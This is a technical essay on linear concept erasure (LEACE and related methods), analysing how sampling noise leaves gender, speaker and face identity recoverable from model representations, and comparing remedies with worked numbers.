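Under the normal model, gender accuracies of 58.6% and 68.5% correspond to r values of about 0.4 and 0.95. If the examples were sampled independently, residuals this large would correspond to fitting on roughly 18,000 and 3,400 examples. The dataset has nearly 400,000 biographies, most of them in the training set, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation for the residuals, especially for the fine-tuned model.

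Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may increase redundancy, meaning that more directions encode the same concept. But redundancy alone can't cause this leakage, because deleting the true mean difference equalises the means however many directions predict gender. A likelier cause is a difference between training and held-out biographies. If fine-tuning used the same biographies as the eraser, the model may have partly memorised them, and their class averages would then differ from those of new biographies. Fitting the eraser on biographies left out of fine-tuning would test this.

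### Many frames from forty speakers

For speech, Naowarat and colleagues used HuBERT, a model that outputs a 768-dimensional vector for each short frame of audio. They fitted erasers on five hours of English audiobook readings by 40 speakers. They then trained the attackers on 70% of the frames from 40 other speakers and tested them on the remaining 30%.

One concept was the phone, the speech sound being spoken at that moment. All 39 phones occur in both sets of speakers, so no class is new. LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting the phone from 87.8% to 29.6%, still above the 7.8% from always guessing the most common phone.

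HuBERT produces 50 frames per second, so five hours contain about 900,000 frames, or 23,000 per phone. If these were independent, the earlier formula for several balanced classes would give an r of 0.25 for a typical pair of phones, which would raise an attacker's accuracy by only about a percentage point. An accuracy near 30% requires an r of roughly 2, the value the formula gives for a few hundred independent frames per phone.

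Shared noise can account for a gap this large. Every speaker utters every phone, so the effect of a deep voice mostly cancels when phones are compared, but the effect of an unusual "r" does not. The attacker's training and test frames also come from the same 40 people, so the attacker can learn how those people's phones differ from everyone else's. Even an eraser built from the true population means would leave those differences in place.

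### When the classes are a sample too

When the classes are a fixed list of phones, enough speech from enough people gives an accurate estimate of every class mean. Speaker identity is harder to erase because the people whose voices need protection usually aren't in the fitting sample. The eraser has to generalize from differences among the sampled speakers to differences among others.

Suppose that we know the means of k speakers exactly. The eraser deletes the k − 1 dimensions spanned by their differences. If the means of all speakers lie in a space of at most k − 1 dimensions, the sampled speakers will generally span it, and the eraser will work for strangers too. But if the means are spread evenly over q dimensions, with q larger than k − 1, the eraser deletes on average a fraction (k − 1)/q of the squared separation between two new speakers. This leaves

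r² ≈ s²(1 − (k − 1)/q)

With 40 speakers and q = 100, 61% of the squared separation survives, no matter how long each speaker talks.

Once the fitting sample has more speakers than the representation has dimensions, the differences between speakers usually span the whole representation, so removing all of these differences would delete everything. The eraser must therefore keep some directions, and new speakers can still differ along them.

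### Forty speakers, then 1,172

Naowarat and colleagues tested this by fitting LEACE on 40 speakers and evaluating it on 40 others. A linear attacker identified the test speakers from a single frame with 79.9% accuracy before erasure and 54.4% after. SAL also gave 54.4%, as expected if both methods remove the same subspace. Deleting 40 random directions instead left accuracy at 77.4%.

They then fitted LEACE on the attacker's own training data, and accuracy fell to 2.7%, the majority rate. They take this as evidence that the first eraser had overfitted to its 40 speakers. But any linear attacker trained on the eraser's own fitting sample falls to the majority rate, so the result would have been the same whatever had caused the earlier, higher accuracy.

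An eraser fitted on 1,172 speakers, none of whom were in the test, is more informative. Naowarat and colleagues varied the number of directions it removed.

| Fitting speakers | Directions removed | Speaker accuracy | Squared separation left (approximate) | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.9% | 100% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 40 | 54.4% | 55% | 12.5% |
| 1,172 | 40 | 39.7% | 37% | 12.4% |
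| 1,172 | 100 | 23.8% | 20% | 12.6% |
| 1,172 | 200 | 15.4% | 11% | 13.2% |
| 1,172 | 300 | 11.3% | 7% | 14.0% |
| 1,172 | 500 | 6.9% | 3% | 17.1% |
| 1,172 | 700 | 3.7% | under 1% | 36.6% |

(The fourth column is a rough conversion from accuracy. It assumes normal scores and 40 speakers who are all equally far apart.)

At the same rank, fitting on 29 times as many speakers reduced accuracy by only 15 percentage points. Removing more directions had a larger effect. Removing 300 raised the phone error from 12.2% to only 14.0%, but by 700 the error had tripled.

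The last row is weak evidence of where speaker information lies, because only 68 directions are left and a small set of random directions is a poor basis for recognising speakers. Naowarat and colleagues found that 40 random directions gave a speaker accuracy of 7.5%, while 39 random directions gave a phone accuracy of 57.9%. Removing any 700 directions would probably have caused much of the same damage.

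An earlier study of other speech models found a similar gap between familiar and new speakers. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, deleted the principal components of the speakers' average vectors. For the larger of their two CPC models, the error in identifying 40 speakers was 82.3% when they fitted the components on those speakers and 65.5% when they fitted them on 251 others. Random guessing would give an error of about 97.5%. When they used the components from the 251 speakers, deleting more than about 50 raised the error only slowly, and Liu and colleagues judged that the later components were overfitted. In HuBERT, by contrast, removing 100 directions instead of 40 lowered accuracy by another 16 points. Fitting on more speakers may have made the later directions more reliable,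 but the models also differ.

### Faces

Face identity has the same structure. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) averaged 20 photographs of each of 320 people, removed the directions in which the averages differed most, and tested on 80 other people. They measured the share of same-person pairs that a verifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people. For the image model CLIP on celebrity photographs, removing 64 directions lowered this share from 7.3% to 6.6%, and removing 192 lowered it to 3.5%.

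With 192 directions removed throughout, adding more people to the fitting sample did not steadily improve the results. For CLIP, the rates with 320, 640, 1,280 and 2,000 people were 3.5%, 6.7%, 6.7% and 1.5%. For DINOv3, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. It may be that 320 people are already enough, but the measurement is too coarse to tell. The test had about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match already exceeds the target rate of one in 10,000.

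George and colleagues also argue that the identity subspace is compact and carries over between datasets, because subspaces fitted on two face collections had a largest principal-angle cosine above 0.99. That cosine measures only the smallest of the 192 angles, so the other 191 could be much larger. Even two random 192-dimensional subspaces of CLIP's 512-dimensional space would have a largest cosine of about 0.97. Better evidence for transfer is that erasers fitted on one collection often worked about as well on the other, although not for every model.

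### Examples, classes or dimensions

The speaker results could come from too little speech per speaker, too few speakers, or a concept that needs many dimensions. The rank sweep gives a rough limit on how much the third explanation can account for. When the eraser removes the 40 leading directions estimated from 1,172 speakers, about 37% of the squared separation remains. A better estimate of those directions would leave less, so at most about 37% lies outside the best 40. The fall from 55% to 37% must come from better estimation, because the eraser removed the same number of directions both times.

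It is unclear whether the estimate improved because the larger set has more speakers, because it has about 24 minutes of speech from each instead of 8, or both. Fitting on 1,172 speakers with 8 minutes each would separate the two effects. It would also be useful to fit the eraser on different recordings of the 40 test speakers, which would change only the examples and keep the classes the same. The published results include neither comparison.

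The phone results make it less likely that a shortage of speech is the whole explanation. With the same five hours, the same 40 fitting speakers and almost the same number of classes, LEACE left 27% of the attacker's advantage over the majority rate for phones and 67% for speakers. The obvious difference is that the speaker task includes classes absent from the fitting sample. But phones and speakers may also differ in how many dimensions they occupy and in how much noise their frames share, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributes.

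Even the steady decline as the eraser removes more directions has two possible explanations. Speaker identity may be spread over hundreds of dimensions, or noise may have mixed a smaller speaker subspace with irrelevant directions, so that the eraser has to remove many directions to remove all of it. Repeating the sweep with 300, 600 and 1,172 speakers would help distinguish these explanations, because the number of directions needed should keep falling as speakers are added only if the second is correct.

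The recordings all come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and *Content Leakage in Librispeech* reports that speakers can be identified by the distinct books they read. HuBERT's vectors reflect the surrounding words as well as the voice, so the attacker may be identifying speakers partly by their books. An eraser fitted on other readers of other books would be unlikely to remove this information.

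## What reduces the error, and at what cost

By the scaling formula, 1/r² ≈ 1/s² + m/(d − 1), the residual of a given concept falls if the effective count m rises or if the noise spreads over fewer dimensions. Some remedies raise m or reduce the number of noise dimensions. Others assume something about where δ lies, or narrow the set of examples that the eraser has to protect. A few popular remedies do none of these and leave the leakage unchanged.

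The comparison assumes a representation with 768 dimensions, a concept with s = 2 and 5,000 balanced fitting examples, which give m = 1,250 and r = 0.73. A linear attacker with unlimited data can reach an AUROC of 0.697, down from 0.921 before erasure. Published held-out tests cover larger samples, refitting on released data and extra learned directions. There seem to be no such tests of reducing the dimension first, using sparse estimates of δ or splitting the fitting sample, so the numbers for those methods are predictions from the formula.

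### More labels, better balanced

More labels raise m. With 10,000 examples instead of 5,000, the best AUROC falls to 0.647, and Jin and colleagues' learning curves show that leakage keeps falling as the sample grows. Adding labels doesn't require the old data, because EleutherAI's LEACE software keeps running totals of the covariance and cross-covariance and can update them batch by batch, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*.

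If only 10% of the 5,000 examples are positive, m is 450 and the best AUROC is 0.780. Someone who can choose which examples to label should therefore aim for equal numbers of positives and negatives. Whether the class means are equal doesn't depend on how common each class is, so an eraser fitted on a balanced sample also suits a population in which positives are rare. But the added positives have to be typical. If they came from a keyword search, their mean may differ from that of all positives, and adding more of them won't correct the difference.

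Balancing by discarding negatives makes things worse. With 500 positives and 4,500 negatives, throwing away 4,000 negatives lowers m from 450 to 250.

### Fitting on the data to be released

An organisation that publishes a fixed collection can fit the eraser on that collection. The collection is then the whole population of interest, so δ̂ is exactly the difference to remove and the noise ξ is zero. He and colleagues did this on the chest radiographs, erasing tube status within each diagnosis, and the linear attacker fell to chance (0.502 and 0.483). With two other image models, the linear attacker scored between 0.496 and 0.539, compared with 0.575 to 0.666 when they fitted the eraser on different patients. Neural network attackers still scored about 0.66 with all three models.

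Erasing within each diagnosis leaves tubes easier to detect than LEACE does, because by design it preserves the association between tubes and collapsed lungs. In the main experiment, with erasers fitted on other patients, an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.857 after this eraser and 0.804 after LEACE. But a linear classifier also detected collapsed lungs better after this eraser, with an AUROC of 0.865 compared with 0.731 after LEACE.

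None of this helps with later inputs, because they come from the wider population, where the class means differ by δ rather than δ̂. In the running example, the eraser leaves no residual gap in the published records, but new records passed through it still have r = 0.73.

Refitting can even help an attacker who already knows some of the published labels, through the same reversal that spoils cross-validation inside the fitting sample. If the attacker knows the labels of a fraction f of the records, the squared length of the reversed gap among the rest averages, in whitened units,

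(d/m) · f/(1 − f)

With f = 0.2, the attacker can reach an AUROC of about 0.61 on the remaining records. With f = 0.5, the figure is 0.71, no better than if the eraser had come from a separate sample. This calculation assumes the known records are a balanced random selection. The radiograph experiment didn't test this attack, because its attackers had no labels from the release.

Updating a release is also risky. Suppose an organisation publishes some records, refits the eraser after collecting more data, and publishes the same records again. The first version lacks only the direction δ̂₁ and the second lacks only δ̂₂, so anyone who can match the two versions of a record can reconstruct the original, apart from rounding. The organisation should therefore publish each record only once.

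When every label is available, the edit can use each record's own label. EleutherAI's Oracle LEACE does this and makes a smaller edit, but EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on the result. He and colleagues tested an older method that subtracts the component predicted from each image's tube label. It raised a neural network's AUROC within a diagnosis from 0.877 on the raw embeddings to 0.944. The overall difference between images with and without a tube includes the effect of collapsed lungs, so subtracting all of it overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis.

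### Reducing the dimension first

Principal component analysis can compress the representation before erasure. If the output contains only the k retained components, d becomes k in the formula and s becomes s_k, the separation within those components:

1/r_k² ≈ 1/s_k² + m/(k − 1)

Keeping 100 components that hold 90% of the squared separation gives an r_k of 0.28 and a best AUROC of 0.578. Getting the same result from labels alone would take about 39,000 examples. Discarding the other 668 components also removes everything else in them, which may include information the intended users need.

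If the eraser works on the 100 components but the output includes the other 668 unchanged, the separation in those 668 survives whole. Assuming that the two sets of components are uncorrelated within each class,

r² ≈ r_k² + (s² − s_k²)

which gives an AUROC of 0.687. Nearly all the benefit has gone, because a tenth of the original squared separation is almost as large as the entire residual of the plain eraser.

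### Covariance shrinkage and cut-offs

LEACE needs an estimate of the covariance as well as of δ. As Thornton (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation*, explains, the sample covariance S is a poor estimate when examples are scarce relative to dimensions, and the standard remedy blends it with a simpler matrix. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage uses

(1 − α)S + ασ²I

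where σ² is the average variance and the data determine α. Oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) chooses α by a different formula, which converges much better on small normal samples according to the documentation of the software library scikit-learn.

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary LEACE, and α = 1 gives mean projection. Every value in between also removes δ̂, so leakage to an unregularised refitted attacker stays the same.

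What shrinkage stabilises is the size of the edit. LEACE subtracts δ̂(q·x) from each point, up to a constant, and chooses the q that minimises qᵀΣ̂q subject to q·δ̂ = 1. An investor solves the same problem when looking for the least risky portfolio with a given expected return. Donoho and Ghorbani (2018), in *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model*, work out how much risk a wrong covariance can add. In terms of erasure, their result limits the mean squared edit to at most

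(κ + 1)²/(4κ)

times the minimum, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2). For a sample covariance from 5,000 examples in 768 dimensions, κ is about 5.2 and the limit is 1.9. The typical factor for normal data is much lower, about 1/(1 − d/n), or 1.18. For the earlier simulation with 64 dimensions and 64 pairs of examples, the same expression gives 2, close to the measured damage of 2.13. Shrinkage can therefore help a great deal when n is near d, but it has little to correct at 5,000 examples.

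In erasers that delete classifier weights, by contrast, the covariance helps determine the deleted direction. Jin and colleagues deleted one classifier direction from the hand-contact photographs in coordinates whitened with OAS. The median AUROC after deletion was 0.838 when they estimated the covariance from 200 photographs and 0.639 when they used all 17,206.

Cut-offs need more care than shrinkage. Jin and colleagues raised any covariance eigenvalue below a ten-thousandth of the largest to that threshold, which keeps the matrix invertible, so LEACE still removes δ̂. If a cut-off instead treats small eigenvalues as zero, LEACE ignores their directions and removes only the part of δ̂ in the remaining ones, so the class means differ even on the fitting sample. Eigenvalues that are exactly zero in the fitting sample don't cause this problem, because δ̂ has no component in their directions.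 If the cut-off ignores 68 of the 768 directions and the whitened δ is spread evenly over all 768, the best AUROC rises from 0.697 to 0.741.

A cut-off on the singular values of the cross-covariance decides how many concept directions to remove. A binary concept has only one, so the eraser removes either δ̂ or nothing. With a single 0/1 label and whitening by the total covariance, the population singular value is

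p(1 − p)s / √(1 + p(1 − p)s²)

For s = 2 and 0.5% positives, this is 0.0099. With enough data to estimate this value accurately, a fixed tolerance of 0.01 would therefore skip the concept, even though a linear score can detect it with an AUROC of 0.921.

### Assuming that the difference is simple

Shrinking δ̂ by a single factor, as the James–Stein estimator does, can improve its estimated length but doesn't change its direction. Improving the direction requires an assumption that justifies treating some components differently from others.

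One such assumption is that the concept shifts only a few coordinates (sparsity). The eraser can then set the small entries of δ̂ to zero. A common threshold is √(2 ln d) standard errors, which few coordinates exceed by chance. In the running example this is 3.6 standard errors, or 0.10 within-class standard deviations. If the concept shifts 20 uncorrelated coordinates equally, each shift is 0.45, so thresholding keeps all 20 and removes nearly all the noise in the others. The best AUROC after erasure falls to 0.54.

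If the concept instead shifts all 768 coordinates equally, each shift is only 0.07. The threshold then discards about 86% of the coordinates along with their signal, and the best AUROC is 0.906. When the sparsity assumption is wrong, an eraser that relies on it can therefore be far worse than the plain eraser.

Correlation between coordinates also weakens the case for sparsity. If the concept shifts only one coordinate, and the others predict a fraction R² of that coordinate's within-class variance, then after whitening its noise counts as much as the noise in 1/(1 − R²) independent coordinates. This is ten coordinates when R² = 0.9.

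Hand contact doesn't appear to be sparse in the video model's features. Jin and colleagues repeated their test of replacing coordinates with averages, this time on 21,290 photographs. Replacing the 50 coordinates that best predict contact lowered a retrained classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001 more than replacing 50 random coordinates did.

One can also assume that δ lies in a known k-dimensional subspace, perhaps one found on an earlier dataset. The eraser projects δ̂ onto that subspace, then removes the projected direction. The output keeps all 768 dimensions. The residual is again r_k² + (s² − s_k²), since any part of δ outside the subspace remains. With k = 100, the projection reduces leakage only if the subspace contains at least 89% of the squared separation.

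With several classes, removing only the leading estimated directions preserves more of the representation than full erasure does, but it can't reduce leakage. These directions lie inside the subspace that the full eraser removes, so a linear attacker can still compute every score available after full erasure, as well as others.

### Removing extra directions

It may seem safer to remove a few more directions in case δ̂ missed. Suppose that the eraser has removed δ̂ and that the residual gap, in whitened coordinates, is a vector g of length r in the remaining d − 1 dimensions. Now remove k further directions at random. The squared components of g along any perpendicular set of d − 1 axes add up to r², and by symmetry each random axis has the same expected share. The removal therefore takes away k/(d − 1) of the total on average:

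r² becomes r²(1 − k/(d − 1))

Erasing 20 random directions removes 2.6% of the squared residual and lowers the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.695. Erasing even 300 lowers it only to 0.656, which helps less than doubling the number of labels.

A more plausible plan is to split the fitting sample into halves, estimate the concept direction in each and remove both. Let the two estimates be δ + ξ₁ and δ + ξ₂. Removing both also removes every combination of them, in particular

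½(δ̂₁ + δ̂₂) = δ + ½(ξ₁ + ξ₂)

½(δ̂₁ − δ̂₂) = ½(ξ₁ − ξ₂)

The average of the two half-sample estimates equals the pooled estimate if both halves have the same class balance. δ cancels in the half-difference. If the noise is normal, the half-difference is also independent of the pooled estimate, because the two halves have equal variance. It is therefore a random direction, and deleting it removes only 1/767 of the squared residual. Splitting the sample into ten parts would likewise give the pooled direction and nine random ones.

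After the first few, directions from a series of classifiers may add little, though they aren't random. Jin and colleagues fitted ten classifiers on about 800 photographs, and removing their directions lowered the AUROC of an attacker trained on other photographs from 0.822 to 0.665. The formulas predict an AUROC of about 0.70 after removing only the mean difference estimated from the same number of photographs. Extra directions help more when the concept spans many dimensions, as speaker identity may.

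### The running example in numbers

| Remedy | Residual r | Best AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain eraser, 5,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.697 | – |
| 10,000 examples | 0.53 | 0.647 | 5,000 more labels |
| Refit on the release: published records | 0 | 0.500 | A label for every record |
| Refit on the release: later inputs | 0.73 | 0.697 | – |
| Keep 100 components, drop the rest | 0.28 | 0.578 | 668 dimensions |
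| Same, but output the rest unchanged | 0.69 | 0.687 | – |
| Covariance shrinkage | 0.73 | 0.697 | – |
| Threshold, concept in 20 coordinates | 0.13 | 0.537 | – |
| Threshold, concept in all coordinates | 1.86 | 0.906 | – |
| Two half-sample directions | 0.73 | 0.697 | 1 more dimension |
| 20 random extra directions | 0.72 | 0.695 | 20 dimensions |
| 300 random extra directions | 0.57 | 0.656 | 300 dimensions |

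(The published-records row applies to attackers without labels from the release. The rows with 100 components assume that these hold 90% of the squared separation.)

Combining more labels with fewer dimensions works well because the noise depends on the ratio of dimensions to labels. With 10,000 examples and 100 retained components, the best AUROC is 0.556. Reaching that level in all 768 dimensions would take about 77,000 examples.
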